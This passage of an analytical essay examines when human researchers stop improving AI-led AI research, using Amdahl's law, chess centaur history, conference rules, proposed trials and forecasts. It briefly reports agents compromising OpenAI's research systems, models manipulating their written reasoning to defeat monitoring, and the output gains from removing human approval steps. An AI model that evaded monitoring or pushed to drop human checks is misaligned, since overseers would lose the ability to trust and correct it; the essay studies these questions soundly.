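If AI time is practically unlimited, the limit becomes the number of analyses worth doing. Suppose there are only 30 such analyses. Thirty copies of the AI, each doing one analysis and one review, would finish in nine minutes. The human would need three hours for the reviews and would not improve the result.

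So the argument depends on AI time staying scarce. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* states that comparative advantage protects human jobs if something limits AI but not people, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on energy and land for data centres.

Computing still seems to be scarce inside the laboratories. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the following week the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. Researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the freed chips, because the work they moved onto them made up for about 85% of the decline.

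Scarcity gives an hour of human work some value, but that value may be too low to justify a salary. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people to horses, which still have some uses but are far less numerous than before the car. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* adds that when the supply of labour grows much faster than the other things workers need, each additional worker produces less. In a laboratory, those other things include experiments. If thousands of agents are already waiting for results, an extra reviewer, whether human or AI, can contribute little.

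### When people become the slowest part

The two amateurs on the ZackS team could keep up with their three engines, but a laboratory can run thousands of agents. If people must still do some steps before the work can continue, those steps limit how fast it can go.

Amdahl's law gives the limit. According to *AI's most important number has never been measured*, it comes from a four-page paper on parallel processors published in 1967. If a share *f* of the original working time cannot be shortened, and the rest becomes *s* times as fast, then

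overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*f*. If humans must do 5% of the work in sequence with the AI, the limit is 20. The last column below shows how much faster the process would become if the AI also did the human steps, at the same speed as the rest.

| AI's speed on its 95% | Overall speed-up | Share of time spent on human steps | Further gain from removing them |
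|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 34% | 1.4 times |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 84% | 6 times |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 98% | 51 times |

The law shows that human work becomes more important as everything else speeds up, and people often cite it as a reason to expect a lasting human role. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort. But the last column shows a growing reason to remove the human steps. With AI that is 100 times as fast, a laboratory that removed them could finish six times as many projects as one that kept them. Even if half of those projects failed because nobody had checked them, it would still have three times as many successes. Centaurs never faced this trade-off, because a freestyle player could not use the time saved on one game to play five more.

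*AI's most important number has never been measured* argues that *f* does not depend on the technology. That is true if a law reserves the work for humans, but if people do the work only because they are better at it, *f* will fall as the AI improves.

It is also easy to get *f* wrong. Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If non-coding work were a fixed half of a researcher's job, code output could at most have doubled.

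A laboratory can also reduce the number of slow steps it needs. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* grants that choosing experiments very well could partly make up for their being no faster, but maintains that the slowest step can still hold back a complex process.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as many small decisions, some of them "novel", meaning not covered by the AI's existing knowledge. In the model, human effort either grows in proportion to the size of the task or stays constant, with nothing in between. So as long as a fixed fraction of decisions is novel, giving agents longer projects would not reduce the human share of the work. Better AI could still reduce that fraction. If human work fell from 5% to 1% of the original time, the maximum speed-up would rise from 20 times to 100 times.

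Slow experiments weaken the case for removing people. If human steps and experiments each account for 5% of the original time and neither can go faster, research can become at most 10 times as fast, and removing the human steps would only raise that limit to 20. If people can do their part while an experiment is running, removing them may save no time. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* guesses that 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast, would speed up progress by a factor of only about 20.

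Other sciences have more steps that AI can't speed up than AI research does. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to protected genomic data, visas and peer review, which can take months or years. A company that trains models on its own computers avoids most of these, so people may have less time to adapt in AI research than in biology.

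### Work that has to have a human in it

A chess move works equally well whether or not anyone understands it. Research communities want more than a correct result, as shown by the rules for the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that papers about as good as those at major conferences, but done almost entirely by AI, are becoming more frequent. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now solve an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. Such authors probably could not answer questions about their own papers or suggest what to study next.

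STOC lets authors use AI, but they must disclose any substantial use. The *Call for Papers* requires every author to be human and to take responsibility for the paper. No one may submit more than five papers. Authors must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes, and the *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to present it and show their own understanding of the work. AI may help with the slides. Reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, so a paper with a correct and important proof could be rejected because none of its authors can explain it.

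The rules are only partly about understanding, because the organisers also feared receiving too many papers to discuss properly. The two previous conferences had about 800 submissions each, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new limits. STOC's public list has 1,665. The organisers call the rules experiments, and reviewers don't have to watch the videos. Conferences also exist partly so that people can learn from one another, and a company looking for a faster algorithm may not care about that.

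Another conference, FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, has moved in the same direction. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced that authors may now use AI to create content, which the previous year's rules prohibited. Authors must disclose substantive uses and remain fully responsible, and an AI still can't be an author.

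These rules don't depend on humans making the research better. A human is *useful* if they improve on what the AI would have achieved alone, and *required* if a rule, an audience or the purpose of the work makes their participation necessary. After the crossover, humans are no longer useful in this sense, but they may still be required. Correspondence chess still has human champions, although nobody knows whether they add anything to their engines' play.

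The same person can be both useful and required, and a blind comparison of the team's work with the AI's could show whether they were useful. If the team's work was better, the human was useful. If there was no difference but the organisation still could not publish or deploy the AI's version without a person's approval, the human was only required.

In safety research, human approval may be part of the aim. Suppose an AI tests a new model and reports that the model is safe. The report may be more accurate than a human expert's, but if people don't yet know whether they can trust such systems, they need evidence they can assess for themselves. People may also want to decide how much risk is acceptable, even if an AI could predict the consequences better.

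OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats human involvement as a goal in itself. In an essay quoted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), he wrote that the challenge is to automate AI research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". This can mean deliberately accepting slower progress. After agents compromised OpenAI's research systems in July 2026, people at the company ordered a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, which made the results worse if measured only by research output.

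Requiring human approval can't provide much protection if the people approving don't understand what they are approving. Pachocki warned that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to check its intentions, because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning or complete some complex tasks without writing any. He expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident people are in monitoring. But a company under pressure to move faster could let the approval step become a formality or drop it. Pachocki wants the safety frameworks that companies now follow voluntarily to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies.

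## How to estimate when the human advantage will end

Forecasters can apply the chess record to research by counting years, measuring how far the machine has surpassed the best humans, or tracking how often people still improve the machine's work. Counting years requires the least data but the boldest assumption, that AI for research will improve at about the pace of chess engines.

### Counting years

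| Start | Years to the Freestyle Battle, 2014 | Years to the Ultimate Challenge, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 17 | 20 |
| First freestyle tournament, 2005 | 9 | 12 |
| An engine wins a freestyle qualifier, 2007 | 7 | 10 |

Either end date is defensible, and the choice of start date changes the answer by ten years. To use any row, a forecaster also has to find the matching event in research. Nobody has held an open contest between research teams and AI working alone, so research has no event to match those of 2005 or 2007.

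Several events in AI research could count as the equivalent of Deep Blue's win, and each gives a different starting date. Agents beat experts at two-hour machine-learning problems in 2024. By November 2026, models usually matched or beat skilled people on the coding and optimisation tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used. They have not caught up at designing new tests of AI, so that task has no starting date yet. In chess, the human advantage lasted 17 to 20 years after Deep Blue's win. Adding that interval to 2024 and 2026 puts the end of the human advantage in AI research between 2041 and 2046.

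Those dates are probably too late. Gwern thought a serious research effort after Deep Blue would have ended the centaur era in chess sooner, and companies now put far more effort into AI for research than anyone put into chess engines. Gwern estimated that the era lasted at most a year in Go. Based on these two games, the method gives estimates ranging from one year to twenty.

### Measuring the gap in skill

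One way to estimate when the human advantage in AI research will end is to measure how far above the best humans chess engines were when human help stopped visibly improving results. This skill gap might carry over to AI research better than the number of years it took in chess, because the gap does not depend on how fast the machine improves.

Kasparov held the record human rating in 2005, at 2851, and Magnus Carlsen raised it to 2882 in May 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes engine ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, where Rybka passed Kasparov's record in 2006. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* estimates strength from the quality of the moves instead.

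| Year | Engine | Rating | Basis | Lead over the human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Shredder | 2990 | Quality of moves | 139 |
| 2005 | Hydra | 3160 | Quality of moves | 309 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | Swedish list | 51 |
| 2014 | Stockfish 5 | about 3290 | Rating quoted for Naroditsky's match | about 410 |
| 2017 | Best in the Top Chess Engine Championship | at most 3230 | Games between engines | at most 348 |
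| 2017 | AlphaZero | just under 3500 | Developers' estimate | about 610 |

The engine ratings come from different scales, none of which is the human scale. This is why the best publicly tested engine appears to have lost at least 60 points between 2014 and 2017, even though engines did not get worse.

Elo ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, and engines play almost entirely against other engines. Regan counts only a few hundred serious games between people and computers in forty years, and at most a dozen for any major version of one machine. So whoever runs an engine rating list has to choose its overall level. According to a history in the forum thread *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026), the Swedish association lowered all its ratings by 100 points in 2000 because the top engines looked too strong compared with humans. Without that cut, and with no other changes, Rybka's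 2006 lead over Kasparov's record rating would have been 151 points instead of 51.

The time limit matters too. De Billoëz notes that Stockfish 17.1 is rated almost 3800 in blitz (very fast chess) and 3600 in slower games. John Kominek, who tests engines as a hobby, replied that neither figure is wrong, because they come from separate rating pools.

Rating gaps between engines also tend to be wider when the engines play each other than they would be against people. Kaufman, who works on the engine Komodo, suggests in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* that this is mainly because testers start engine games from randomised openings, whereas a weaker human often aims for a drawish one. To estimate the gap against people, he proposed in a 2019 discussion with Picado, *CCRL scaling versus human player*, keeping 70% of the gap on the testing group CEGT's list, or perhaps 85%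 of the gap on the slower list from another group, CCRL. He also thought that an engine rated 2700 by CCRL would earn more than 2800 against people.

We can use these rules of thumb to roughly convert Stockfish's 2014 rating to the human scale, if we assume that the quoted rating is on a scale like CCRL's. Stockfish was rated 590 points above 2700. Keeping 85% of that gap and adding it to 2800 gives about 3300 on the human scale, and keeping 70% gives about 3210. That puts Stockfish about 330 to 420 points above Carlsen's record. If we take AlphaZero as the upper end for 2017, human help stopped visibly improving results when engines were somewhere between 330 and 610 points above the best human. At those gaps, the best human would score between 3 and 13 points in 100 games against the engine.

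Superhuman play therefore came well before the crossover. Regan estimates Deep Blue's 1997 rating at 2850, give or take 190 points, which is almost exactly Kasparov's record rating. In 2005 Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½, but in the first freestyle tournament, held the same year, both Hydra machines finished well behind two amateurs with home computers.

The lead over humans may still be the wrong distance to measure. A helper can only correct an engine that makes mistakes, so what matters is how far the engine is from perfect play. Regan explains how draws limit that distance. If an engine can draw a share *d* of its games against any opponent, it scores at least *d*/2, and no opponent can be rated above it by more than

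x = 400 × log₁₀((2 − d)/d)

An engine that can always draw half its games against a perfect player is at most 191 Elo points weaker than that player, and one that can always draw 90% is at most 35 points weaker. A centaur can't be stronger than a perfect player, so its advantage over the engine can't exceed those limits. Research has no such limit, so people might still find improvements when an AI is 610 points ahead of them, if anyone could measure such a lead.

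Nobody can currently estimate when the human advantage will end. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. For example, doubling a model's time horizon from 27 to 54 hours doesn't make it twice as good at research or put it any particular distance above the best researcher.

Evaluators could build something closer to a chess rating by asking judges to compare an AI's work with an expert's, without telling them which is which. If judges preferred the AI's work in ten cases out of eleven, the AI would be 400 points ahead. But unreliable judges would make the gap look smaller. If they could identify the better work only 80% of the time, even an AI that was better in every case would win 80% of comparisons and appear to lead by 241 points. Its measured lead would stay at 241 points even if it improved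 far beyond the range in which chess centaurs lost their advantage.

### Tracking the value of overrides

When a researcher redirects an agent, nobody sees what the agent would have done otherwise. A laboratory can find out by copying the agent's session at the moment the researcher steps in. One copy follows the researcher's instruction and the other continues with the agent's own plan. Judges then compare the finished results without knowing which copy produced which.

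Repeating this with each new model would show how the human advantage is changing. Suppose the researcher's version is better in 60% of cases with one model, 55% with the next and 52% with the one after. If good and bad interventions have equally large effects, people still help on average, but their advantage is shrinking towards zero. If bad interventions usually do more harm than good ones do good, people may already be making the work worse on average, so the judges should also estimate how much better or worse each intervention made it.

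Unlike counting years, this method could give a warning before the crossover. But the human advantage becomes harder to measure as it approaches zero. Even with perfect judges, a laboratory would need nearly 4,900 copied sessions to detect the 52% figure.

The closest published trend measures how much research AI leads, not whether humans still improve it. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. That percentage would rise whether researchers were handing over work because they no longer improve it or because they have too many agents to follow closely.

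Counting overrides also leaves out what people contribute before the session starts. A researcher who picks an excellent question and then never interrupts would appear to add nothing. To measure that contribution, the laboratory would have to let the AI choose its own question in one of the copies.

### A trial with three arms

A laboratory could settle the matter for one kind of research at a time. Take day-long projects to make model training more efficient. Each project would go to three arms:

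- *AI alone*, with an ordinary computing budget.
- *AI with a researcher*, with the same budget and eight hours of the researcher's time.
- *AI with extra computing*, which works alone and also receives computing worth the researcher's pay.

A researcher paid $500 an hour would cost $4,000 for the day, so the third arm gets $4,000 more computing than the others. Comparing the team with the first arm tests for the crossover as this report defines it, while comparing it with the third arm tests whether the researcher helps more than spending the same money on computing.

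Evaluators should draw the projects at random from real requests, since a hand-picked set would probably favour clearly defined work. The researchers should already use the model every day and be free to accept everything it proposes. The laboratory should assign them to the trial, because volunteers may trust AI more or less than their colleagues do. People also write an agent's prompts and tools, so these should be identical in all three arms.

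Software can grade some results, such as how fast a model trains. For the rest, judges would compare two results at a time without knowing which arm produced them. An AI could first rewrite every report in the same style, because human phrasing might reveal which reports came from the team. The evaluators could also include some pairs where they already know which result is better, to measure how often the judges are right. To learn which kinds of intervention helped, the evaluators would log each one and copy a sample of the sessions, as described above.

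The number of projects depends on how small a difference matters and how good the judges are. The formula used earlier for chess gives these figures for an 80% chance of success, assuming no ties:

| Aim | Perfect judges | Judges right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a team that is better in 60% of projects | 190 | 540 |
| Detect a team that is better in 55% | 780 | 2,200 |
| Rule out 55% when the team and the AI are really equal | 780 | 2,200 |

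The last row is the relevant one for the crossover. A small trial that finds no difference, such as the 2017 chess tournament, proves very little. To conclude that people no longer help, evaluators need a 95% confidence interval whose upper end is below a margin they chose in advance, here 55%. The margin is a judgment, because small gains can accumulate over many projects, and a laboratory might want to keep researchers who improve 53% of them.

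With 2,200 projects, researchers' time would cost $8.8 million and the matching computing another $8.8 million. If each arm's ordinary budget were $600, the median daily spending at OpenAI in August, the trial would cost about $22 million before grading. That is a lot for a nonprofit evaluator, but 45 of OpenAI's heaviest agent users would use about that much computing in a month, at public prices, if they kept up their November peak.

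Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Ten researchers would need about a year to work through 2,200 projects. METR's time horizons double more than three times in a year at the current pace, so the result would describe an obsolete model. A hundred researchers could finish in about a month, so only a large laboratory is likely to run the full trial in time. Others could start with projects that software can grade, which need about 780 comparisons.

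If the team beats both the AI alone and the AI with extra computing, the researchers are still worth their pay. If it beats the AI alone but loses to the AI with extra computing, the crossover has not arrived, but the laboratory would do better to buy more computing. The crossover has come for this kind of work when the interval for the team's advantage over the AI alone lies entirely below the margin. One such result could be specific to the model tested, so the evaluators should repeat the trial with its successor.

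The crossover could appear earlier than it really is because eight hours may be too little time for a researcher to understand what the agent has done. An average over all researchers could also hide a few who still add a lot. With 100 researchers and 2,200 projects, each would complete only 22, too few to identify those researchers reliably.

Other problems could make the human advantage appear to end later than it does. If the agent can't use the extra $4,000 well, perhaps because nobody has set it up to run many attempts and choose the best, the third arm will look weaker than it should. Judges may also prefer a plan they can follow to a better one they can't. The laboratory could run both experiments for the most important proposals and see which worked.

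### What current forecasts predict

Nobody has run such a trial, and most public forecasts are about when AI will match human researchers. As long as the best researchers can outperform the AI without its help, teaming them with it should produce better work than the AI alone. These teams are therefore unlikely to lose their advantage before AI matches the best researchers at the same work. In chess, teams kept their advantage for years after that point.

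The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes the most detailed forecasts. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland's median date for it was January 2030, Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029.

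One method extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to a twentyfold speedup. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The method depends on guessing how large a speedup corresponds to an AI that could replace the engineers.

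Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts earlier. The forecasters all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Both definitions compare AI alone with people who have no AI. The equivalent point in chess was when a sponsor would rather have entered Hydra than Michael Adams, and centaurs were still beating Hydra then.

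Their main reason was METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. They inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the total speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. At 1.4, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3, which would remove much of the reason for the change.

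Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would be so significant. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so to double its pace, researchers would have to find better methods two to three times as fast. If labour and computing matter equally in finding them, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. This estimate measures uplift, and a tenfold uplift is possible both before and after the crossover.

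Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His argument starts from mathematics, where AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. It did so by working persistently and connecting ideas from different areas. Patel thinks AI research rewards these abilities even more than mathematics does, because laboratories want methods that work and care little about theory for its own sake.

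He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability. This is a good argument that AI can match researchers at solving problems, but it leaves open whether someone who asks better questions could still improve on the AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel adds that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning capabilities. A human colleague who remembers why an earlier experiment failed might supply some of what they lack.

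Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a November discussion with Kokotajlo, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil doubts that AI can keep accelerating its own development for long with a fixed supply of computing and data. His median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, is between them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows development.

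| Forecast | Date | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, Lifland and colleagues | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | AI against engineers without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, Lifland and colleagues | 2027 | AI against the best researchers without AI |
| AI as good as the best AI researchers, Patel | Within a couple of years | AI against people |
| Full automation of AI research, Kokotajlo | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Research without people |
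| Full automation, Erdil | Median 2040 | Work without people |
| End of the "centaur phase" in software, Amodei | Perhaps a few years | The crossover |

Only Amodei's forecast is directly about the crossover. Of the other milestones, full automation is the closest to it, but a company might remove people to save time while they were still improving each project, or keep them for safety after they no longer improved it.

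These dates may be unreliable, since recent forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI did this in September 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

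Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months, up to three times as long. Amodei's Davos forecast about software engineers gave six to twelve months from January 2026. If the same ratio holds, it should come true between July 2026 and January 2029.

Past forecasts were too late, but many forecasters have already adjusted, so it would be a mistake to move every current forecast earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Their record suggests that AI may match researchers sooner than most people expect, while laboratories may take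 longer to reorganise around it. None of the forecasts Todd scored concerned whether people improve on AI working alone, so they don't show whether predictions of the crossover tend to be early or late.
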